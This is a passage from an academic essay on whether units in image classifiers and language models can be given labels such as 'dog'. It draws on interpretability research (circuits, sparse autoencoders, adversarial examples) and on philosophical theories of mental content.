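The connections between units provide better evidence. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit, meaning a group of units and the weights that link them, through four layers. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the units in one pathway inhibit those in the other. The last units in the circuit receive positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to heads facing either way. A unit that responds to a head joined to a neck has positive weights from the earlier head unit only on the side where the head should be. The network could have used a simpler rule that ignored the positions of the eyes, fur and snout, in which case "dog-head parts" would have been the better label.

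This evidence is also relevant to new images, because the weights determine the unit's response to every picture. Removing part of the circuit should also cause particular errors. According to Olah, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

The account of the circuit still depends on labels for earlier units, such as "snout" and "eye", and each label needs its own evidence. Olah and colleagues gathered the most evidence for curve detectors, which are units in an early layer that respond to curved edges. They set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the resulting unit behaved much like the original. But they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for. Adversarial examples show that many small contributions can add up to a large one, so an account based on the large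 weights could correctly predict a unit's response to photographs of dogs and still be wrong about its response to a slightly altered picture of something else.

### Units with several unrelated triggers

The same network contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the synthesised pictures, Olah and colleagues saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, not a subtle feature common to all three. Such units, which they call polysemantic, are a serious obstacle to tracing circuits, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah reports that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, so the dog-head units may not be typical.

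Superposition explains some of the mixing. One layer of the network has a unit for cars, with positive weights from window detectors at the top and wheel detectors at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs, and has no pure car unit. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units and does little harm as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together.

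A researcher who tested one of these units only on photographs of animals might conclude that it was an excellent dog detector. They would see its response to cars only after adding street scenes.

### Labels that failed

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an effect of this kind in the language model BERT. For each unit, the researchers compared the sentences that activated it most strongly in several collections of text. The top sentences from one collection could suggest a clear theme, and those from another a different one. They found the same effect for directions in a layer. They attributed it partly to the collections, since each covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write in English.

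Synthesised pictures can mislead even when they look clear. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that the synthesised picture for a unit showed whatever they chose, although it was unrelated to the network's behaviour on natural pictures. That result shows only what tampering can do, but they also found that ordinary networks process synthesised pictures very differently from photographs. A synthesised picture may therefore activate a unit strongly through different processing from that used for photographs, which would make it poor evidence of how the unit responds to photographs.

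In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, whether a unit's response to a new image counts as a failure can depend on the label chosen for the unit. In an article on Goh and colleagues' research, OpenAI describes a unit that responds to pictures of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another unit responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, so people can use dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. "Piggy bank" is therefore the wrong label for that unit. OpenAI calls it a finance unit, which fits both responses but is more abstract and doesn't imply that any particular object is in the picture.

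Written explanations allow a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues read each explanation as a claim that a unit activates on all and only the inputs that refer to a given concept. The claim is wrong if the unit activates without the concept or stays inactive when the concept occurs. They tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for units in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Even the explanations with the most confident scores had high error rates. When the researchers changed the units' activations, they found little or none of the effect on the model's output that the explanations implied.

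### Features found by sparse autoencoders

If a unit's several triggers come from superposition, one remedy is to separate them first and label the results. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition, are the most popular tool for this. An autoencoder learns a long list of directions d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub>, and so on, and approximates a layer's activations e as

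e ≈ z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + b,

where b is a constant and training favours solutions in which most of the z values are zero for any one input. Each z is one number computed from the picture, so researchers can label it just as they would label a neuron.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the scoring of written explanations to such features in image models. They cut each picture into 16 tiles and had a captioning model describe every tile. A language model inferred a feature's concept from the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated the feature. It then predicted the feature's activation on every tile of ten other pictures, five that strongly activated the feature and five random ones.

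The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. Even 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in activations. Shuffling the captions brought the score to about zero, so the explanations carried some information. In a small survey, people who tried the same task on two features did worse than the language model. The scores may understate how well the labels fit, because captions lose visual detail. But the test also misses many false positives, because random pictures are seldom close enough to the concept to show, for example, whether a "dog" feature would also respond to a wolf.

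Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested labels on pictures that differed in one respect. They began with photographs of birds for which people had recorded attributes such as the pattern of the breast. For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the records, using the F<sub>1</sub> score:

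F<sub>1</sub> = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of the feature's activations that occur on birds with the attribute, and R is the share of birds with the attribute that activate the feature. False positives lower P, and misses lower R. Up to three features could represent an attribute together, and the group counted as active if any member was. An image generator then edited the photographs, for instance by changing a plain breast to a spotted one without altering the rest of the bird. If a label was right, the matching features should switch on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

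Groups of features matched the attributes better than single features did in all four types of autoencoder. But a good match on the original photographs did not guarantee the right response to the edited ones. In one type, TopK, larger groups kept improving the match up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In a second test, the researchers removed objects such as umbrellas and cars from everyday scenes. Single features that matched the labels better tended to respond less well to the removal. A label chosen for its fit with one set of photographs may therefore be a worse guide to how a feature responds when someone changes what the label names.

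Features can also earn good scores when their directions are close to random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on language models but kept part of each one at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their explanations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing a feature produced a targeted change in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. A plausible explanation and a high score are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The results do not show that trained features are meaningless, since the restricted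 autoencoders still learned something. Klotz and colleagues' editing test was better at exposing autoencoders that had learned nothing, since its scores fell to nearly zero for untrained ones.

### Small changes to the input

Adversarial examples raise the question of whether these features are any more stable than a classifier's outputs. The most detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for changes to a single token (a word or part of one) that would alter a text's features most. In their main experiment, only 20% to 30% of the originally active features were still among the most active after such a change. One-token changes could also switch off about 90% of the features that the researchers targeted individually. The model's underlying activations changed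 much less. A simple classifier trained to read the text's general topic or tone from those activations had an error rate at most 4.5 percentage points higher than before.

Ordinary changes had less effect than adversarial ones. Replacing a word with a synonym reduced the overlap in active features to around 70% but never switched any of the selected individual features on or off. In the adversarial tests, the researchers assume that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, but a single word can change it more than that. If the new word introduced a new subject, a correctly labelled feature should respond.

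This difficulty does not arise with image models, because people can hardly see the changes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted an autoencoder into CLIP's image network, so that later layers worked from its reconstruction. Small adversarial changes still made the model choose the wrong class in most cases. The changes must therefore have altered the activations of some features, as attacks did in Gorton and Lewis's experiments, even though the pictures looked the same. So for at least some features, a label that names something visible will be wrong about pictures extremely close to ordinary photographs.

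### Freiesleben's two criteria

Freiesleben proposes that part of a network represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, but argues that single units rarely meet either condition.

On the first condition, Network Dissection found that only a small fraction of the units in a ResNet scored above 0.04 for any concept. About a quarter of the concepts matched at least one unit, and "airplane" matched up to 37. On the second condition, Freiesleben cites later experiments in which removing units reduced performance on the relevant classes by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

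That inference is doubtful. If 37 units carry the same signal, removing one should do little harm because the others remain. Experiments on single units therefore cannot show what would happen if all 37 were removed. The small losses are good evidence against calling any one of them *the* airplane unit, but they leave open whether the network relies on the group to recognize airplanes. Olah's experiment with right-facing heads is closer to what Freiesleben asks for, since removing a unit impaired the network in the way its label implied.

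Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training loss that made units respond more or less selectively to particular classes. Reducing selectivity could improve accuracy, and it made networks more robust to natural changes in the images. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy. A network that performs well on new images may therefore have fewer units that anyone can label.

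### Duede's doubts about content in units

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) questions whether we have any reason to expect a unit to stand for something in the world. He compares networks with two kinds of scientific model. In a detailed scale model of a bridge, each part corresponds to a part of the bridge. A lattice gas models a fluid as points that move on a flat grid. It can reproduce the overall flow, but the grid is not part of the fluid's structure. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs correspond to things in the world, but argues that, for the units in between, we are justified only in treating the network like the lattice gas.

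Duede answers two common reasons for thinking otherwise. The first is that networks build complex concepts out of simple ones, layer by layer. He replies that this assumes what it should prove, because although each layer is a mathematical function of the one before, functions can be combined without combining meanings. The second is that the content might be spread across many units. He replies that if every unit helps to represent everything, changing the training data slightly, or just training again, alters what each unit contributes, so a unit's content would be too accidental to specify.

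The second reply does not rule out content in the units of a particular trained network. Retraining may put the dog-head response in a different unit, or in none, without affecting the evidence about the unit that has it now. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in four different network designs, although they call their evidence that features recur across networks anecdotal and offer it only for simple features. The first reply is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever assigns the label. The dog-head circuit partly meets that burden, since the argument for it rests on the measured weights and not on a general belief that networks build concepts from parts. But it provides evidence about only a few units in one network, and little about the thousands that the team did not understand.

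### Directions and groups of units

Many of these objections concern the choice of a single neuron. One reply is that the network may instead represent a concept as a direction in activation space. For example, neuron A's activation might equal the strength of a dog signal plus the strength of a car signal, while neuron B's equals the dog signal plus twice the car signal.

| Picture | A | B | 2A − B |
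|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The label "dog" fits neither neuron, since A responds equally to dogs and cars and B responds more to cars. The combination 2A − B tracks the dog perfectly, and a later layer can compute it with two weights, so the network doesn't need a separate neuron for dogs.

Freiesleben describes a method called testing with concept activation vectors, which finds such directions in real networks. Researchers collect pictures with and without a concept, record a layer's activations for each, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The candidate direction is the one at right angles to the classifier's boundary. They measure whether a small step in that direction changes the network's predictions, so the method is partly a test of Freiesleben's second condition. In one network, the direction for red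 affected the classification of fire engines. Autoencoder features can also pass practical tests of this kind. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports using them to defend CLIP against misleading written words more successfully than earlier methods.

Some concepts may not correspond to one direction either. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco unit and suggest that a direction or some more complicated structure might carry the information. In Klotz and colleagues' bird experiment, groups of up to three features still did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the full set of activations, so the network held information about the birds that the features had not isolated. Part of the reason may be their rule that a group is active when any member is active.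 This rule suits a concept with separate cases, such as heads facing left and heads facing right. It suits "striped belly" less well if one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a plain belly would then activate the group.

### Wrong label or wrong unit?

Studying directions instead of neurons corrects the choice of unit, but the label can still be wrong. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the pictures used to find a "basketball" direction, the direction may stand for orange. A neuron could be mislabeled in the same way if the pictures don't separate the two properties. A layer also has infinitely many directions, so a researcher who searches among them is more likely to find one that matches a label by accident.

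The two failures call for different experiments. If a dog unit responds to a wolf or a toy dog, researchers can keep the unit and test other labels, such as "snout" or "dog-like head", on pictures that fit some of these labels but not others. If it responds to cars, they should first look for a direction along which the dog signal varies while the car signal stays constant. The label "dog or car detector" might fit the unit's activations well enough, but it would poorly describe a network whose later layers separate the two signals again.

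Sometimes neither expanding the label nor choosing another direction produces a short label that holds up on new images. An adversarial change can activate a dog direction through hundreds of small overlaps with other features, which may have nothing in common with each other. Adding them all to the label would make it useless as a summary, and another direction would have its own overlaps. Researchers can then either keep "dog" with known exceptions or give up on a short label for the unit.

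## Can a unit represent dogs and still respond to things that are not dogs?

A dog unit that responds to a slightly altered picture of a cat may still represent dogs. Someone who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk is thinking of dogs, which is why the thought is wrong. If a state could represent dogs only by never responding to anything else, this mistake would be impossible.

The same defence would work for any label. Someone could call the unit a teapot detector and dismiss all its responses to dogs as errors. Anyone who says the unit represents dogs has to explain why it represents them rather than some property that dogs share with the altered cat.

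### The disjunction problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why the simplest causal theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, fails. Dogs cause a person's dog thoughts, but so do foxes in poor light. On this theory, those thoughts would mean "dog or fox", and a person who took a fox for a dog would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. Similarly, a classifier unit that responds to both dogs and altered images of cats would represent "dog or altered cat".

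A label's list of triggers can keep growing until it covers the set S of all pictures that turn the unit on. The label "a picture in S" is correct for every possible picture, because it only restates the unit's intrinsic function with a threshold. The scores researchers use to choose labels do not prevent this, since adding a real trigger to a label usually improves its fit. A forum discussion, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, gives the example of a neural state that responds to the actress Halle Berry. If its content is judged by shared information alone, it might as well be "Halle Berry, or Halle Berry impersonator".

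A theory of content has to exclude several kinds of cause, and those in the Encyclopedia's list have rough counterparts in classifiers.

| Unwanted cause of a dog thought | Counterpart for a dog unit |
|---|---|
| A fox in poor light | A wolf or a toy dog |
| A drug, or an electrode in the brain | An adversarial change that exploits a quirk of one network |
| The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" | The written word "dog", for a model such as CLIP |
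| The image of a dog on the retina | The array of pixel values |

The last row is the distality problem, the problem of explaining why the thought is about the animal and not some nearer link in the causal chain. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, argue that a theory must solve this problem and the disjunction problem together. They examined 8 basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids, and found that none solves both.

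### What does a frog see?

Philosophers often test theories of representation on a simpler detector, in the frog's visual system. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies where it lives. The visual state that triggers the snap might represent a fly, frog food, or only a small, dark, moving thing. If the frog snaps at a passing pellet, the state is wrong on the first two readings and right on the third. Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide where the frog lives. Detecting either would then have helped the frog's ancestors equally, so evolution gives no reason to prefer one reading.

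The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories describes two leading answers. For Ruth Millikan, the content depends on the mechanism that uses the state. The tongue fed the frog's ancestors only when the state coincided with food, so the content is frog food. For Karen Neander, the content depends on what the visual system can respond to. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, and evolution cannot select for a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so the content is a small, dark, moving thing. On her theory, the frog represents the pellet correctly, but it can still make mistakes, as when a brain-damaged frog tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

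Other philosophers choose "fly", or accept that there is no definite answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues against the last option because, if the content of prey-detecting neurons were indeterminate, the content of many human brain states would probably be indeterminate too, which fits badly with cognitive science.

We face the same choice with the dog unit. "Dog" corresponds to frog food, because a dog's presence makes the response correct. Certain patterns of fur, outline and fine detail correspond to the small, dark, moving thing, because they are what the network can respond to. Dogs and these patterns almost always occur together in the training pictures.

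### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske proposed that a state can acquire its content during training. A teacher presents dogs, foxes and stuffed dogs in good light until only real dogs trigger the state. After that, the state represents dogs, and if anything else triggers it, it misrepresents that thing as a dog.

A classifier stops learning when developers stop changing its weights, so the critics' objection that learning has no clear end applies less to classifiers than to children. On this theory, a unit that responds to an altered image of a cat after training would be misrepresenting the cat as a dog, which is the result wanted by those who say the unit represents dogs.

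Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. If the learner had seen a fox just before the lessons ended, the fox would have triggered the state too, so perhaps the learner acquired the content "dog or fox". One could reply that the teacher meant dogs, but then the content depends on someone's intentions, which the theory was supposed to avoid. With a classifier, we know that something other than a dog would have triggered the state, because the finished network has the same weights it had at the end of training. The altered cat would therefore have turned the dog unit on at that point too.

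Shortcuts cause a different difficulty. In Dretske's strict sense, a state indicates something only if that thing is certain to be present when the state occurs. A star unit that never erred during training on the star and moon pictures would have indicated position and shape equally well, so the learning period gives no reason to choose between them. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures, deer were labelled "dog". The dog output learned to indicate deer, yet the network did far better than chance on ordinary test pictures. Dretske's theory seems to imply either that the network's correct "dog" answers misrepresented dogs as deer, or that the dog output represented a faint pattern all along.

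Dretske discussed a similar case in nature. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. Either they misrepresent where the mud is, or they correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field. Pasting the source tag from the horse photographs onto a picture of a sports car is a similar manipulation.

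In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the nearer signs of it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. No fixed list of nearer signs would then match what the creature's internal state indicates. A classifier fails this test once its training ends, because its weights no longer change. But the requirement also seems to exclude innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

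### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution is that a state means dog if dogs cause it and all its other causes trigger it only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if the other causes did not. Foxes, for example, trigger dog thoughts only because dogs do. This dependence must hold now, not just in the history of how the state arose.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits come close to the test this theory needs for the horse tag. In the edited pictures, the older classifier's response to horses depended on its response to tags, and not the other way round. On this theory, the content was therefore "tag", and the classifier was right to respond to the tagged sports car. The theory gives a less clear answer for the classifier as a whole, because in other pictures it responded to the horse and rider.

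An altered cat image makes it hard for Fodor's theory to give the unit the content "dog". If all dogs changed their appearance overnight, they would stop activating the unit, but the altered cat would still activate it, so its effect does not depend on the unit's present connection with dogs. The same objection arises for human vision. After such a change, dogs would no longer cause dog thoughts, but doggish retinal images still would. If dogs activated the unit only through a single pattern, the theory would make that pattern the unit's content. If ears, fur and fine detail can each activate the unit independently, there is no one connection on which the others depend, and the unit may have no content.

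Adversarial changes that exploit a quirk of one network also affect the unit independently of dogs. Adams and Aizawa raised a similar problem about electrodes, which could presumably trigger almost any brain state without involving the thing that state represents.

Critics also doubt that Fodor's dependencies could exist unless the state already had a meaning. This objection is weaker for a classifier, because the dependencies follow from its weights and researchers can test them by editing pictures. But these tests seldom support the claim that a unit represents dogs.

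### Training as a selection process

Teleological theories hold that a state's content comes from its function, the job for which selection kept it. Networks did not evolve, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the training of language models as a form of artificial selection. Weight settings that reduce the loss tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower loss. This difference may not matter, because a thing's function depends on why it was kept, not how it arose. Some theories of function require selection among copies, but Justin Garson argues that keeping some items and discarding others is enough. Nicholas Shea also allows functions that come from learning or design, and Landau and Keren think this could extend the approach to AI.

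High activation in an output unit lowered the loss when the picture had the label "dog", and people gave it that label because it showed a dog. On a theory like Millikan's, the unit's content is therefore plausibly "dog", and its response to the altered cat is an error. Awkwardly, the same reasoning implies that if people had labelled every wolf a dog, the content would include wolves, because responding to them would also have lowered the loss.

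Neander's theory starts from what the network can respond to, such as fur texture and fine detail, but it allows a unit to represent more than pixel values. If selection favoured responding to something near as a means of responding to something further away, the state represents the further thing. A unit that responds to pixel patterns produced by a dog's coat would then represent something like "animal with this sort of coat". Responding to an altered cat would be an error, because the cat has no such coat and the attacker wrote the pattern into the file. But the relabelling experiments left open whether the faint patterns come from the animals at all. If they do not, the response is not a mistake about any animal's coat, so it is still unclear whether this theory counts it as an error.

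A response that comes only from a quirk is easier to judge. It never helped to lower the loss, so it can count as an error under both theories.

### When training rewarded the shortcut

In the star and moon pictures, sorting by position lowered the loss, and the trained network did not respond to shape. Training rewarded this behaviour, so it would be odd to call it a malfunction of training. On Neander's theory, the star unit represents position, so its response to a moon in one of the stars' usual corners is correct. On Millikan's theory, the unit's response succeeded in training because the picture showed a star, so its response to the moon is an error.

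Paul Pietroski challenges the second answer with invented creatures called the kimu. A mutation gives the kimu a state that responds to red and makes them climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state means there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski thinks the state surely represents red, because the kimu would run to a red flag in a crowd of snorf and might not recognise a snorf in front of them.

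An X-ray classifier that had learned only to identify the hospital would give a high pneumonia score to a healthy patient from Mount Sinai and a low one to a sick patient from the National Institutes of Health. The classifier that Zech and colleagues trained was better, since it could also rank scans from a single hospital. But the hypothetical one resembles the kimu, and it seems too generous to say it represents pneumonia when it cannot distinguish sick from healthy patients at either hospital.

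Millikan accepts the consequence for the kimu because she holds that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. The same distinction explains why a doctor is right to call the X-ray classifier's score for the healthy patient wrong. But on this view, saying that the score represents pneumonia gives us a standard for judging the score and almost no information about what the classifier has learned to detect.

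### Output units and hidden units need different verdicts

An output unit can also represent dogs in a much simpler way, by convention, because the designers assigned it to dogs. Philosophers distinguish this kind of meaning, which people give to things like percent signs, from the underived meaning they attribute to thoughts. Under the convention, the unit's response to the altered cat is an error whichever theory of mental content is true, and that is enough for a user who wants to count the classifier's mistakes. However, the convention would hold even if the weights were still random, so it gives no evidence that the network has learned to represent dogs.

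The case for learned content is much less secure. A dog output represents dogs on a theory like Millikan's, but may represent only a doglike appearance on Neander's. It probably doesn't represent dogs on Fodor's theory, and Dretske's leaves the question open wherever a shortcut was as reliable a cue as the dog itself.

No convention determines what a hidden unit represents. Under teleological theories, it can still have a function, which is its contribution to lowering the loss, but that contribution depends on how later layers use its activation. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that an internal state represents something only if it drives appropriate behaviour as well as carrying information. They recommend Harding (2023), which turns such philosophical criteria into tests on networks.

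There is a reasonable case that the dog-head units in InceptionV1 represent dog heads even if they sometimes respond to other things. Their signal comes from a circuit that assembles the parts of a head, and the network has to distinguish many breeds. If such a unit responded to something else and pushed the later layers towards a dog breed, we could call the response an error. But for the unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the response to cars may be as useful to later layers as the response to cats. If so, neither response is a mistake, and the unit represents "cat face or car front", the kind of disjunctive content that philosophers usually try to eliminate.

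Freiesleben speculates that, if prediction is the only goal, most useful concepts are ones people do not use. Many hidden units may therefore have functions we have no word for. An unexpected response from a hidden unit should count against its label unless someone can show that the rest of the network handles it as an error.

### Does sensitivity to tiny changes rule out perception?

Tyler Burge sets a more demanding condition in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argues that perception, unlike merely registering stimulation, requires constancy, the capacity to represent a thing's size, shape or colour as the same even when the stimulation it causes varies greatly. For example, a person walking away casts a smaller and smaller image on your retina but does not seem to shrink. A system without such capacities may carry useful information about its surroundings without perceiving them.

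Constancy does not require a stable response to every possible change in an image. Human constancies also break down in some conditions, which is how many visual illusions work. An adversarial change seems to be a serious failure of constancy, because the classifier's answer changes to "dog" while people still see the same cat. But adversarial changes are rare among all changes of their size, and random changes of that size usually have little effect. A classifier could cope with most ordinary variation in how a dog looks and still be vulnerable to adversarial changes.

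Ordinary variation provides better evidence. The camera-trap classifier's error rate more than doubled at new locations, which suggests that its animal labels did not cleanly separate the animal from the place. The dog-head circuit responds to heads facing either way, which is a start towards constancy but not enough, because a unit can give the same output for two arrangements of pixels by combining two separate pattern detectors. Showing constancy in Burge's sense would require evidence that the network separates the animal's lasting properties from the effects of viewpoint and light, which training on labels alone does not directly reward.

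Making a network resistant to tiny changes would not answer the question either, because the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested still had different category boundaries from people.

### Cappelen and Dever's externalism about AI

Burge's condition concerns what a system can do, whereas Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), emphasise the system's relations to the world outside it. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses credit applicants. They ask what would make its output a statement about a particular applicant, and they doubt that we could find out by inspecting its internal workings alone.

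Cappelen and Dever begin with externalist theories of human language, which hold that words have broad content. On Saul Kripke's account, for example, a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to when the person was given that name. Such theories usually mention human intentions, which a program may lack. Cappelen and Dever propose to work out what those intentions contribute and look for something else in AI systems that contributes the same thing. They suggest that a system's causal history could link a name-like state to a person, and that a function could explain how the system applies a property to that person.

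On this approach, a classifier's dog output can be about dogs because the classifier was trained on labelled photographs of dogs. If it labels an altered picture of a cat as a dog, it has made an ordinary error. Relying on a shortcut doesn't prevent the output from being about dogs either, because externalists generally allow that people can think about things they are bad at recognising. For example, a child who mistakes anything with a saddle for a horse can still think about horses.

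The classifier's history contains both horses and tags, so this approach needs a reason to say that the output is about horses. The obvious reason is that people chose the label because of the horse. That may be acceptable for an output unit, whose role depends on human practice anyway, but it does little to show what a hidden unit represents, because a hidden unit has a causal history but no label that people gave it. The approach therefore makes it easier to defend a claim about what a classifier's answers are about than to defend a dog label on one of its internal parts.

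### Do adversarial images affect people?

If people respond to adversarial images as networks do, responding to them cannot by itself show that a system fails to represent dogs. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given an image. Most of the experiments used patterns that resemble no familiar object but that a network had confidently classified, for example as a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's 74% of the time. When people had 48 labels to choose from, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

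Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the second figure. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who matched the network on only two images counted as above chance. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data to find how often people chose the network's label.

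| Images and choices in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Odd patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Odd patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Odd patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, 8 to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
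| Altered three-dimensional objects, 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which people chose among four labels for each of ten images. One image was a bright orange curve that the network had called a volcano. People could guess "volcano" from the colour if the other labels were random, but colour no longer helped if the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across the ten images, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time against random alternatives and 28.5% of the time against competing ones; chance would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing among 1,000 classes. These results suggest that people were mostly making sensible guesses from crude features such as colour.

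Guessing a network's answer is also different from being influenced by the alteration. A study by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) was closer to the original puzzle because, as Buckner recounts, its altered pictures could fool people who had limited time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment in which 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its real class and the attacker's target. The alterations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same alterations turned upside down. They were large, changing each pixel value by up to 32 steps, and may have worked partly by covering up useful parts of the picture.

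The other experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes and gave people as long as they liked. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different wrong class, and chose which looked more like one of those classes. For example, they might have to choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 steps per pixel value, people chose the version altered towards that class 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human preference was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew with the size of the change. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 steps, it was about six percentage points above guessing.

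People seem to be slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use. They were more likely to choose alterations made with self-attention networks, which combine information from the whole picture, than those made with convolutional networks. The self-attention alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, so people may have noticed faint changes in shape. When asked to classify single pictures in normal viewing, people still made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

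### Would such errors cost us the concept of a dog?

The effects on people are too small to show that people and networks see images the same way. But if a faint pattern made nearly everyone see a dog in a picture of a cat, we would call it an illusion and wouldn't conclude that people lacked the concept of a dog. Susceptibility to such patterns therefore cannot, on its own, show that a classifier lacks the concept.

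People have other abilities that support our confidence that they represent dogs. They can distinguish what a picture looks like from what it shows. For example, someone can think a cloud looks like a dog without doubting that it is a cloud. According to Buckner, Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks might be good models of how similar things look to people but have never learned to make this distinction. A standard classifier has only one dog score for both looking like a dog and being one. People can also touch the animal, watch it move or ask its owner, and then change their minds.

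The ability to change one's mind may be relevant to content, meaning what a mental state represents. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that the more precisely theories based on an agent's past, such as Dretske's, fit content to what triggered a state, the less room they leave for past mistakes. Buckner instead bases content on an agent's ability to detect its own errors and represent the world better in future. Someone who discovers that the "dog" they saw was a fox and learns to look at the tail is trying to track dogs, even if foxes fooled them for years.

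A classifier with fixed weights cannot correct itself. Developers can train it further on the altered cat with the right label, but they are the ones who notice the mistake and decide to correct it. On Buckner's theory, this inability is a stronger reason to deny that the classifier has a concept of dogs than its mistake about the altered cat is.

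## Does explaining these failures call for a description of the network alone?

When a dog unit responds to an altered picture of a cat, the weights and the pixels together fix its activation. Theories of content differ on what the unit represents in that case but not on what it computes, so anyone who only wants to explain the response might leave content out and describe the network alone.

### The argument for narrow description

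The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The distal label "dog" gives people wrong expectations about the unit's response to some pictures, such as an altered cat.
2. The unit's intrinsic function gives the right activation for every picture.
3. Explanations should use whichever way of classifying units covers more cases.
4. Explanations of a classifier's behaviour should therefore classify its units by their intrinsic functions, not by distal labels.

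The conclusion is about explanation, so someone could accept it and still believe that the unit represents dogs.

*Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan, 1991) examines an analogy Jerry Fodor used to defend a similar conclusion about minds. In the analogy, every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while a certain dime lies heads up, and as a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning the dime over changes every particle from one kind to the other, but physicists rightly ignore the difference because it does not affect what any particle can do. Fodor thought psychologists should ignore differences between exact duplicates for the same reason.

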